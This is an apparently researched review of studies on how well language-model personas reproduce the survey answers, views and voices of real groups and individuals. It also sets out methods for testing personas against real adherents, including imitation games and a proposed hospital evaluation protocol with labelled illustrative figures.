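The scores fell in the predicted order, but the largest drop came between flawed, well-meaning characters and selfish ones. This drop matters more for surveys and debates than the result for villains, because many real people put their own interests first. The gap between paragons and villains is modest, equivalent to about one extra minor inconsistency per character.

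Yi and colleagues also found that models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. This fits the Chinese study of moral dilemmas, in which the dark personas were crude and too wicked. A persona that differs more from the assistant may therefore come out cruder, but not consistently nicer.

Moving a model away from its assistant persona may not fix the problem. Lu and colleagues did this by changing the model's internal activity. A small change made it adopt other roles more fully, but a larger one often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Their test measured whether the model stayed in the role, not whether real people of that kind would recognize themselves in it.

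Neither study compared personas with real adherents, and the study of villains didn't include base models, so it can't show that later training caused the drop. A direct test would measure the distance inside a model between the assistant and each of many real groups, and check whether the personas of more distant groups match their members less well. It would do this before and after preference tuning, using the same questions and the same method of reading the answers. If the distant groups' personas were equally poor in the base model, the more likely cause would be the text it was trained on.

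## Do richer descriptions or further training help?

Most of the personas described so far came from a label or a short profile, which leaves the model to fill in the rest of the person. The best evidence that richer descriptions help comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which based personas on two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults.

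An AI interviewer spoke with the participants about their lives, and each person's answers came to about 6,500 words. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt and asked the model to predict that person's answers.

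### What the 85% figure means

The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o and reported that the personas reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. People gave the same answer again only about 80% of the time, and the researchers divided the personas' accuracy by that consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her original answers and her persona matches 68% of her original answers, the persona scores 68/80, or 85%.

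In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a rewritten version with new simulations by Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides each result by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
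| Demographics, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
| Participant's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The result therefore held up with a newer model, although the same team repeated it on the same participants. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations. A predictor that knows nothing about the person already scores 75% (first row), which makes the 85% less impressive. Demographics close only about 5% of the gap between that predictor and people's own consistency, while interviews close half of it, and interviews and survey answers together close two thirds.

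People's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a persona's accuracy either. Someone with an 80% chance of saying yes each time she is asked will repeat her earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A persona that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, which gives it a score of 118% (80/68). The GPT-4o personas scored 105% on whether a participant's mother had worked.

The interviews helped mainly because of the facts in them. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Bullet-point summaries, which removed the participants' way of speaking, worked almost as well as full transcripts (68.7%). So did a random fifth of each transcript (67.1%). The facts came from the participants, unlike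 the invented details that moved simulated elections to the left.

Interviews did not help with the economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to share. Predictions based on demographics were off by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those based on interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28.

### When the profile doesn't cover the question

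Ahn and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion from other data. They reanalyzed a set of studies by Peng and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 played people who had earlier answered more than 500 survey questions. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the persona's. They then calculated how much of the remaining variation among people the personas explained:

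- with an empty persona, 0.10%
- with demographics, 2.19%
- with the full record of earlier answers, 4.44%

More detailed descriptions helped, but the personas still mostly missed how each person differed from the average. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

Ahn and colleagues reassigned each persona's answers to a different participant in the same study. Shuffling destroys individual fidelity but leaves the average and spread of answers to each question unchanged, so scores based only on those can't show whether personas match individuals. In 10,000 shuffles, the 4.44% fell to at most 0.036%. The personas therefore contained some real information about the individuals, but very little.

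Human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. In a related dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average persisted. GPT-4.1-mini's personas explained 5.3%. Most of the persistent variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. A general profile reveals such tastes only if it includes related information. The personas captured question-specific views that accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about government policies, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions about other topics.

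This probably explains much of the disagreement with Park and colleagues. The General Social Survey covers family, work, religion and politics, which people talk about when they tell their life stories. The GPT-4o personas got participants' marital status right 97% of the time but their views on spending for space exploration only 33% of the time. In the economic games, the correlation between interview-based personas and real people was just 0.11, compared with 0.44 for people's own repeated choices. A long interview can support a good persona of a patient if it covers the illness.

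Ahn and colleagues also found that the profiles contained information the language models didn't use. A conventional statistical model given the same records explained 9.0% of the variation in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second, two to three times as much as the language models did. However, it was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which the language models weren't given.

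### Profiles that determine too much

A profile can also determine a persona's answers far more than it determines a real person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. They built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own.

The profile explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. It produced 3.2 times as much variation among Gemini 2.5 Flash's personas as among real people, and 2.4 times as much among GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile, compared with 0.44 for real respondents' answers, but at only 0.28 with the individual respondent's answer. If a persona resembled its respondent only because both resembled the typical answer, the expected correlation would be 0.26 (0.59 × 0.44).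 So Gemini seems to have captured almost nothing about individuals beyond what was typical of their profile.

Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variety. Its answers varied only 12% as much as human answers do after accounting for the profile. Removing details from the profile helps more, but the model partly compensates by relying on other details. When the most influential detail for a question was removed, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three roughly halved the variation that the profile explained.

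The models relied especially on respondents' personal values, and the detail closest in meaning to the question tended to influence their answers most. Adding a relevant detail to a prompt may therefore make a persona more stereotyped, much as the simulated specialists in ancient philosophy sided with Aristotle too often.

Demographic details don't necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two small models the same 31 World Values Survey questions with and without an American respondent's profile. The profile could include eight characteristics, such as age, income and religion. Adding it changed the share of correct answers from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3 4B. Random guessing would get 27.3% right.

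The averages hide differences in how the profiles affected accuracy for each group. For the 45 people with the least education, Llama's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.2%, while for the most educated group it fell from 38.4% to 37.5%. Qwen also improved for the least educated and stayed the same for the most educated. The profiles may have moved the models away from a default that suits educated people, but the least educated group is too small for us to be sure. The largest changes generally occurred in small groups, where a few answers can shift the result. Taday Morocho and colleagues measured only agreement with respondents, so their results don't show whether the profiles made the answers more varied.

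Political details can make personas particularly rigid. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played 500 personas on a simulated Twitter. Their descriptions came from an American election survey. For example, if a respondent had rated a person or group above 90 out of 100, the prompt said the persona loved them. One persona loved Democrats, scientists and journalists and hated Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.

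Half of the posts each persona saw came from an algorithm that favored the opposing party. Even so, almost no personas followed anyone from the other party, compared with 20 to 33% on the real Twitter. Removing the party label and the lists of loves and hates from the descriptions significantly increased ties between the parties, and removing past votes increased them further. Removing the same details only from the personas' public biographies made little difference.

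Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats descriptions as instructions. A person who rates a politician 5 out of 100 may still follow a cousin who votes for him, but a description with the words "You hate" leaves the model little room for that. But the experiment doesn't show that the shorter descriptions were more accurate. Personas with no party stated in their prompts or biographies have less to sort themselves by, so some increase in mixing was almost inevitable.

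Adding interviews and survey answers, by contrast, made personas less politically rigid. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between participants' attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 for personas given only demographics, party and ideology, and 0.38 for those also given interviews and survey answers. People's accounts of their lives probably include details that don't fit their party, which a list of political labels leaves out.

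### Calibration with 74 people

A researcher who can afford a small survey could use it to correct the personas. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,466 South Koreans who had rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. The researchers used 74 of them as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392 from their profiles.

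The table compares predictions of how well people told true claims from false ones. Structure measures whether the predicted ability was related to characteristics such as age and open-mindedness in the same way as among real people. Distribution is the distance between the predicted and real spread of scores. The last column is the correlation between individuals' predicted and real scores.

| Method | Structure (1 is best) | Distribution (0 is best) | Individuals (1 is best) |
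|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Profile, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Profile and five pilot examples, all at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Profile and five pilot examples, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned to write its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned with a separate classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the pilot data gave the best results, but only when an added classifier chose the answer instead of the model writing it. Its lead was clear only on the distribution measure. On the other two measures, its margin of error overlapped with that of a method that used no pilot data and asked about one claim at a time. Changing how the questions are asked takes far fewer resources than training a model, so it is worth trying first.

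When the model rated one claim at a time, adding five examples from the pilot brought the distribution closer to the real one but made the structure and the individual predictions worse. Perhaps the model copied the range of the examples without learning who gave which answers.

Choi and colleagues also tried rectification, which corrects only the average answer to each question:

corrected average = pilot average + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average for the pilot)

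The factor λ is larger when the simulation predicts the pilot's answers well. The correction helped the worst simulation, moving its average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, compared with a true value of 2.04. But it made a more accurate simulation less accurate, moving its average from 2.01 to 2.12. The corrected averages for all four prompting methods were between 2.11 and 2.12, which suggests that they came almost entirely from the 74 real people's answers.

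The researchers examined subgroups only for the best method. Its structure score was 0.85 overall, but 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives, though the estimate for conservatives is very uncertain (range 0 to 0.65). If the pilot had the same political mix as the other participants, it included only about 11 conservatives. Liberals had the worst match on distribution (0.31), so the method didn't consistently favor one political side. A pilot meant to improve personas of a minority should probably include more members of that minority than a random sample would.

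### Training on real people's answers

Larger datasets let researchers train a model on how whole groups answer. According to Choi and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with national results from the World Values Survey and Pew. The training moves the model's probability for each answer toward the share of people who gave it. After training, the models' answer distributions were also closer to the real ones on questions and countries left out of training. This gives the approach an advantage over CultureSPA, which trains a model on its own guesses about a country.

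Results for individuals are weaker. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Choi and colleagues report that the models' prediction errors on unseen experiments were 26 to 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. But when Ahn and colleagues removed the average answers, the better version of one of these models explained 1.83% of the variation among people in 40 unseen studies, compared with 1.77% for GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. The training seems to have taught the model how people in general respond to experiments, which helps it predict an average result but not simulate a particular person.

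Park and colleagues had more success with individuals. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on some participants' answers and tested it on others. The table compares the trained model with Claude Opus 5.5, which had no extra training.

| Model and information | Answers matched | Error in averages | Spread | Correlation between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
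| Trained Qwen, demographics | 62.2% | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Claude, interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Trained Qwen, interview and survey | 75.2% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Real people | 79.5% | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

The error in averages is measured in standard deviations of the human answers, and the spread is relative to that of real people. The last column gives the average strength of the correlation between pairs of answers, which is too high when personas' answers to one question predict their answers to another better than real people's do.

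When the personas were based on interviews and survey answers, training improved them at all four levels of fidelity. When they were based on demographics alone, it made the correlations more realistic but changed little else, so training doesn't replace information about the person. Training also requires real answers to the questions of interest, which could be used to train a conventional statistical model instead. Trained on 200 people's answers to a question, such a model used people's demographics and other survey responses to predict 69.8% of answers correctly, about as many as Claude did from interviews.

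### Better at one level, worse at another

Ahn and colleagues found a clear trade-off when training and test questions differed. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and then tested it on new studies. Training brought the spread of its answers closer to people's, from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the model captured less than half as much of people's question-specific views as before, losses that a measure of spread alone would have missed.

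The economic games show the opposite trade-off. Park and colleagues' trained model reduced the average error from 0.29 to 0.24 by giving the same answer for nearly everyone. Preference tuning also made the simulated philosophers' answers more accurate and less varied.

Even switching to a newer model can involve this trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's survey answers 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, depending on the information in the prompt. But with demographics alone in the prompt, its answers had only 70% of the human spread, while GPT-4o's had 94%. With interviews, the figures were closer, at 84% and 93%.

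All of these training methods use answers to questions that researchers chose. They can teach a model how many Catholics support the death penalty, but not what Catholics would bring up on their own or how they would say it. None of these studies tried training on text that members of a group wrote for one another, which might do more to correct misportrayal, since models often learn about a group from outsiders.

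## How can a persona be tested against real adherents?

A survey question has a short list of possible answers, so researchers can compare a persona's answers with real people's by counting. To judge a debate speech, someone has to read it and decide whether a Catholic or a Kantian could have written it, and Catholics and Kantians are the obvious people to ask. Two ways of asking them predate ChatGPT and were designed to detect human impostors.

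### Spotting the impostor

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted it to politics in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not vice versa. Caplan suggested settling the matter with an ideological Turing test, in which people have to state an opposing view so well that its supporters take them for one of their own. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

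Caplan added that the contestants should come from the same field, because an economist's inability to explain a philosopher's views is not a serious failure. A persona should likewise be compared with people who know the subject, because a model could imitate Kantians better than a random passerby does and still do it badly.

The judges also mustn't know who wrote what. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian's attempt to argue as a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than thought he had succeeded, but they knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, and he believed this had made them more suspicious.

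The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues at Cardiff University developed a similar method, the imitation game. A judge who belongs to a group sends questions to two hidden respondents, a fellow member and an outsider posing as one, and tries to identify the member from their answers. Collins wanted to measure "interactional expertise", the ability to talk like a group's members without sharing their practical skills or experience. A language model is an extreme case because it can only talk. *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014), by Collins and Robert Evans, reports trials with blind people, color-blind people and people with perfect pitch.

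Outsiders seem to be better at passing as members of a group when they hear a lot from it. Reisz's *Imitation of life* reports that in early trials at Cardiff, straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christians. In *Evaluating the imitation game as a method for comparative research* (2021), Evans, Collins and colleagues had non-Christians pose as Christians in several European countries and repeated the games about a year later. They expected the impostors to do well in strongly Christian countries, where everyone encounters Christian practices, and worse in secular ones. The results broadly fit this expectation, with some anomalies. What a model learns about a group presumably depends on what people have written about it, so a model that passes as a member of one group may well fail as a member of another.

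### How well do people do?

Americans are good at posing as their political opponents, at least briefly. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. About half were posing as members of the other party, and they earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from fake ones, and neither group did better with its own side's statements than with the other's.

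A persona that fooled its judges in a test like this would therefore have done no more than an ordinary partisan can. The readers also called too many statements real, so a high share of "real" verdicts means little unless it is compared with the share for genuine members. The fakes did differ from the real statements, because a statistical model sorted about 70% of them correctly, but the readers didn't notice the difference. They also couldn't ask questions, whereas Caplan's judges would be able to.

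In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested whether people agree with the arguments that outsiders invent for them. They recruited 600 people from both sides of British disputes over veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with each reason from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it. The table shows the average ratings by people who held each view.

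| View | Reasons written by supporters | Reasons written by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 |
| For Covid vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| Against Covid vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 |

The opponents' reasons were only slightly less popular, except on vaccines. Brand and colleagues counted a reason as passing if its rating was at least the rounded average for real supporters' reasons. Depending on the topic, 54 to 71% passed.

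The figures for non-vegans show why a test needs this comparison. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons. When the pass mark was a fixed rating of "agree" or better, only 32% of the reasons that vegans wrote on their behalf passed. When those reasons were instead compared with ones that real non-vegans had written, 71% passed.

Editing also helped the impostors. Before the rating, Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person and removed insults, which kept the raters from guessing who had written each one. One participant had called vaccine refusers "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". In a test of personas, though, such contempt is evidence of misportrayal, and an editor shouldn't remove it.

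People do worse when they have to estimate how strongly the other side holds its values. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt gave 2,212 American visitors to a research website a questionnaire about five moral concerns. Participants answered parts of it as themselves and parts as a "typical" liberal or conservative would. The table shows the gaps between liberals' and conservatives' ratings, on a six-point scale, of how relevant each concern is to right and wrong.

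| Concern | Who rates it higher | Real gap | Imagined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Liberals | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Fairness | Liberals | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Loyalty to one's group | Conservatives | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Authority | Conservatives | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Purity | Conservatives | 0.69 | 1.32 |

People got the direction of every difference right, but across both halves of the questionnaire the gap they imagined was typically about twice the real one. This gives a rough human baseline for caricature. If a model's liberal and conservative personas are 1.5 times as far apart as real liberals and conservatives, they are exaggerated, but less so than these people's guesses.

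The baseline is rough, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and may have taken "typical" to mean a party-line extremist. But that doesn't explain all of the exaggeration. The imagined conservative scored 2.46 on the relevance of harm, while even self-described extreme conservatives averaged 3.23.

Members exaggerated their own side too. Conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm, though liberals underestimated it by more than three times as much. In Live Science's *Liberals & Conservatives More Alike Than You Think*, Graham says extreme liberals exaggerated the most and moderates the least. So a conservative judge asked whether a persona sounds like a typical conservative might prefer the caricature. Asking judges whether they hold the persona's view themselves is safer.

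### Imitating Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, used a language model in place of the human impostor. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. Dennett answered ten questions in 40 to 122 words each. The model then answered each question four times, from a prompt that contained only the interviewer's question and Dennett's name.

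The researchers discarded model answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have offended people. They cut the rest to about the length of Dennett's and did not pick the best ones. Judges saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and had to identify his, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than 1,000 pages of his work, picked his answer 51% of the time. The researchers had expected at least 80%. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers picked it 48% of the time. Another 98 people, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, looked for the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and found it 24% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

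The experts' 51% is far above the 20% they would have scored by chance with five options. An expert who recognized Dennett's answer 39% of the time and otherwise guessed at random would get the same score. The model also had four attempts at each question. GPT-3 produced some very good imitations among many poor ones. When the experts rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, his own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's averaged 2.34. Nine of the model's 40 answers fooled none of the experts.

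Some of the experts' success came from how Dennett referred to other philosophers, a clue unrelated to philosophy itself. The experts did best on two questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used surnames or, in one answer, only pronouns.

On two other questions, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's. One was whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett said that today's smart machines have none and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby. Five experts chose his answer, while eleven chose one in which the model said that some existing robots probably do have beliefs. Their mistake was reasonable, because Dennett's early work could be read as willing to attribute beliefs to machines, and he later wrote that he wished he had added a sentence about chess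 computers. A test needs more than one answer from a real adherent, because a short answer can represent the adherent's own view poorly.

Expertise mattered most for answers that were plausible but wrong. In one answer, the model called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave this 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett. People who didn't know his work rated whether a real philosopher might say it, and gave it 3.59, higher than their average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers. Judges who don't know a philosopher's views can tell only whether a persona sounds like a philosopher in general.

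### The imitation tests of 2026

In general conversation, newer models are much harder to distinguish from people than GPT-3 was. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, played Collins's game in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the impostor. They expected the model to fail, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In their final verdicts, the judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

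Many judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, but they were right in only two of the 23 rounds in which they cited it. They did better when they looked at memories, feelings and tastes. This fits an earlier test among rock climbers, by Segersven and Arminen, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Belonging to a group does not make someone a good judge of machines, so judges may need some practice with current models first.

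The researchers' score subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the number of games, which gives 0.03. They counted the model as passing because this did not differ significantly from zero. A model can meet that standard too easily when the study is small. With 36 games, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at 0.36 the judges would be right about twice as often as wrong.

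The test also had little to do with Finnish opinions. The prompt described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, and judges could ask whatever they liked. The model showed it could chat like a Finn, but it could still get Finns' views on immigration or religion quite wrong.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, the Personal Imitation Game, in which an impostor has to pass as a particular person to someone who knows that person. Ten groups of three friends played it first. The interrogator identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, so even human impostors are hard to catch.

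The machine impostor was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by November 2026. It imitated one of the researchers and had access to his autobiography, a personality test and 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. His friends did not know that an AI was taking part.

| Who the interrogator had to choose between | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI and a human friend, both imitating him | AI chosen in 7 of 10 rounds |
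| The researcher himself and the AI | Researcher chosen in 13 of 20 rounds |

Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance. The friends' comments are more informative. Several noticed that the AI overdid his style, using too many emojis and saying "Yo bruh" three times. One friend called the AI incompetent, got no reply, and said that the real person would have pushed back. The AI caricatured an individual much as models caricature groups, and it avoided conflict as other personas do. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to stay on topic.

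The topics included rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade off-topic personal questions, so the game tested the man's manner far more than his beliefs. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of a person failed to fool acquaintances but did much better with strangers. Both results, like Dennett's, support using judges who know the target well.

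### Convincing and correct

A person can pass as a member of a group while rejecting what it stands for. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as a white supremacist on the phone and persuaded the Ku Klux Klan to admit him. His success showed that he knew how Klansmen talked, but it gave no support to their beliefs.

Caplan argued from his test that a view is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if nearly everyone who can explain it comes to agree. Even if this argument holds for people, it doesn't carry over to personas. It depends on someone having understood the view, weighed it and made up their mind, while a model will voice the view and its opposite on request. A flat-earth persona that fooled every flat-earther would therefore be no evidence that the earth is flat.

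A persona can pass as a real adherent and still misstate the group's view. A Catholic persona might mention its parish, sound devout and get the Church's position on withdrawing a ventilator wrong, and a judge who was listening for a fellow Catholic might overlook the mistake. Another persona might state the position perfectly but sound like a chatbot. Judges therefore need to assess separately whether the speaker seems to be a real adherent and whether the group's view is stated correctly.

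### A test, step by step

A hospital that wants to use a Catholic bioethicist persona like the one in ADEPT could combine the best features of these studies as follows.

1. **Fix the target.** The hospital writes down whom the persona represents, such as Catholic bioethicists rather than Catholic patients. It also fixes the model, the prompt, the questions and the pass mark. The questions include some on which Catholic teaching is unpopular and some on which Catholic bioethicists disagree.
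2. **Collect and seal real answers.** Catholic bioethicists answer the questions under supervision, so that nobody uses a chatbot. Whoever writes the prompt can't see the answers. Some of the participants answer again two weeks later.
3. **Add informed outsiders.** Bioethicists who know Catholic arguments but don't accept them answer as if they did, with a bonus for passing.
4. **Generate the persona's answers.** The model answers each question several times, and nobody picks the best ones. All the texts have about the same length and format, but nobody edits what they say.
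5. **Recruit judges from rival factions.** Other Catholic bioethicists, some traditional and some reform-minded, read the texts in random order without knowing who wrote them. For each one they answer "Is this one of us?" and "Is this our view, well put?", and give their reasons.
6. **Compare the three sources.** The hospital reports the persona's results beside those of the real members and the outsiders, for each faction separately.
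7. **Check for disagreement.** The hospital compares the range of views among the members with the range that the model produces.

These invented results show how the two questions can come apart:

| Who wrote the text | "One of us" | "Our view, well put" |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic bioethicists | 72% | 80% |
| Informed outsiders | 60% | 66% |
| Persona | 74% | 58% |

The persona seems slightly more Catholic than actual Catholics do, which may be a sign of caricature, but it states their view less well than outsiders who have studied that view. The persona would have passed a test with only the first question.

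If the judges divide evenly between the factions, the 58% could also be an average of 85% among traditional judges and 31% among reform-minded ones. The persona would then represent one faction well but be presented as representing both. Some gap is natural, because each faction will also reject some texts written by real members of the other, so the persona's gap has to be compared with the gap for the members' texts.

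The hospital shouldn't expect the persona to reach 100% either, since the real bioethicists reached only 80%. A second benchmark is how consistently the bioethicists answer when asked the same questions again, as in the interview study by Park and colleagues. Judges should also see a few texts twice, because a judge who reverses half of her verdicts is doing no better than guessing.

The last step is necessary because judges who read one text at a time can't detect flattening. They would pass a hundred copies of the same excellent paragraph. If the hospital uses many personas, it can give them and the members the same multiple-choice questions, then compare how opinions divide within each group and which views go together. If it uses only one, it can ask that persona to describe how Catholics disagree, and have each faction judge the description of its own views.

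### How many judgments are enough?

In the simplest version of the test, a judge reads one text by a member and one by the persona, and picks the one they think is the member's. A judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. With *n* independent judgments, the 95% margin of error around that figure is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). For 200 judgments this is 7 percentage points, so a result between 43% and 57% is compatible with guessing. For 36 judgments it is 16 points, and for 20 it is 22.

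The judgments are rarely independent, though. Twenty judges might give ten verdicts each, and a judge who is good at spotting the model, or who relies on a misleading cue such as comma use, will tend to be right or wrong repeatedly. If two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones (200/1.9), and the margin of error grows to nearly 10 points. Reusing a few texts has a similar effect, because one bad paragraph can give the persona away to every judge who reads it. Adding judges and texts therefore reduces the margin more than collecting extra verdicts from the same people.

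A result near 50% isn't enough to call a persona indistinguishable from members. The hospital should decide beforehand how far from 50% the result can be, perhaps 10 points either way, and pass the persona only if the whole margin of error falls inside that range. An even split among 200 independent judgments would meet this standard, but an even split among 36 would not.

### Cheaper screens

A full test takes dozens of adherents and weeks of work, so it makes sense to rule out clearly inadequate personas first. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need little or no human data. They had models speak as a man, a woman or an average person and rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims are to particular groups.

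One check is whether the ratings are logically consistent. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. To pass, the average person's rating had to fall between the men's and women's averages on at least 80% of claims, and only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt did so. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average person's rating on every claim within a topic, and 19 of the 96 combinations passed.

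This check can fail a persona over a very small inconsistency. If a model gives a rating of 3.0 as a man, 3.1 as a woman and 3.2 as an average person, it fails because the last rating is outside the range of the first two, though only by 0.1. A model that has erased the difference between men and women will often fail in this way. But a model that rates a claim 1 as a man, 6 as a woman and 3.5 as an average person passes, even if its ratings for men and women are crude caricatures.

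The other check compares the personas with what informed people expect. Male and female personas should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless, and they should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4.1 failed because of a 0.12-point gap on the trivial claims, which was statistically significant but hardly matters. GPT-5-mini's failure was more serious, because its male and female personas barely differed on abortion.

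An early version of GPT-3.5 met the expectation on abortion with a gap of 3.42 points between men and women, nearly double the gap of about 1.8 in the researchers' small human survey. It passed because the check tests only whether a gap exists. People's expectations about the gap's size would be a poor guide anyway, given how much Graham and colleagues' participants overestimated group differences. Comparing the models with the survey revealed the exaggeration and showed that the newer models mostly had the opposite fault, making men and women too alike on divisive topics.

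Neumann and colleagues offer the checks as a first filter, which is their best use. If a model answers differently as a man and as a woman when asked whether a circle is round, its Catholic persona probably isn't worth testing. But neither check looks at a persona's reasons, and a model could pass both even if no member of the group recognized their own views in its answers.

Judge models can read thousands of answers, including the reasons given, and are useful for checking a text against an expert's rubric. They are less suited to deciding whether a speaker is "one of us". When researchers in the study of partisans tested GPT-4 on 48 of the statements in May 2024, it rated even more of them as genuine than people had, including an obviously mocking one. A newer model might be harder to fool, but if it learned about a group from the same outsiders' writing as the persona did, it could accept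 the persona's mistakes because it shares them.

A statistical classifier may separate personas from people when human judges can't, as one did with the fake partisans, but the difference it finds could be one that no member of the group would care about, such as a punctuation habit.

The hospital can use the sealed answers to test a judge model before relying on it. It can have the model rate the texts by members and informed outsiders, without labels, and compare its ratings with the human judges' verdicts. If they match, the model can help screen later versions of the persona. If the model rates the outsiders' texts higher where the Catholics preferred their own, the hospital shouldn't use it to judge a Catholic persona.
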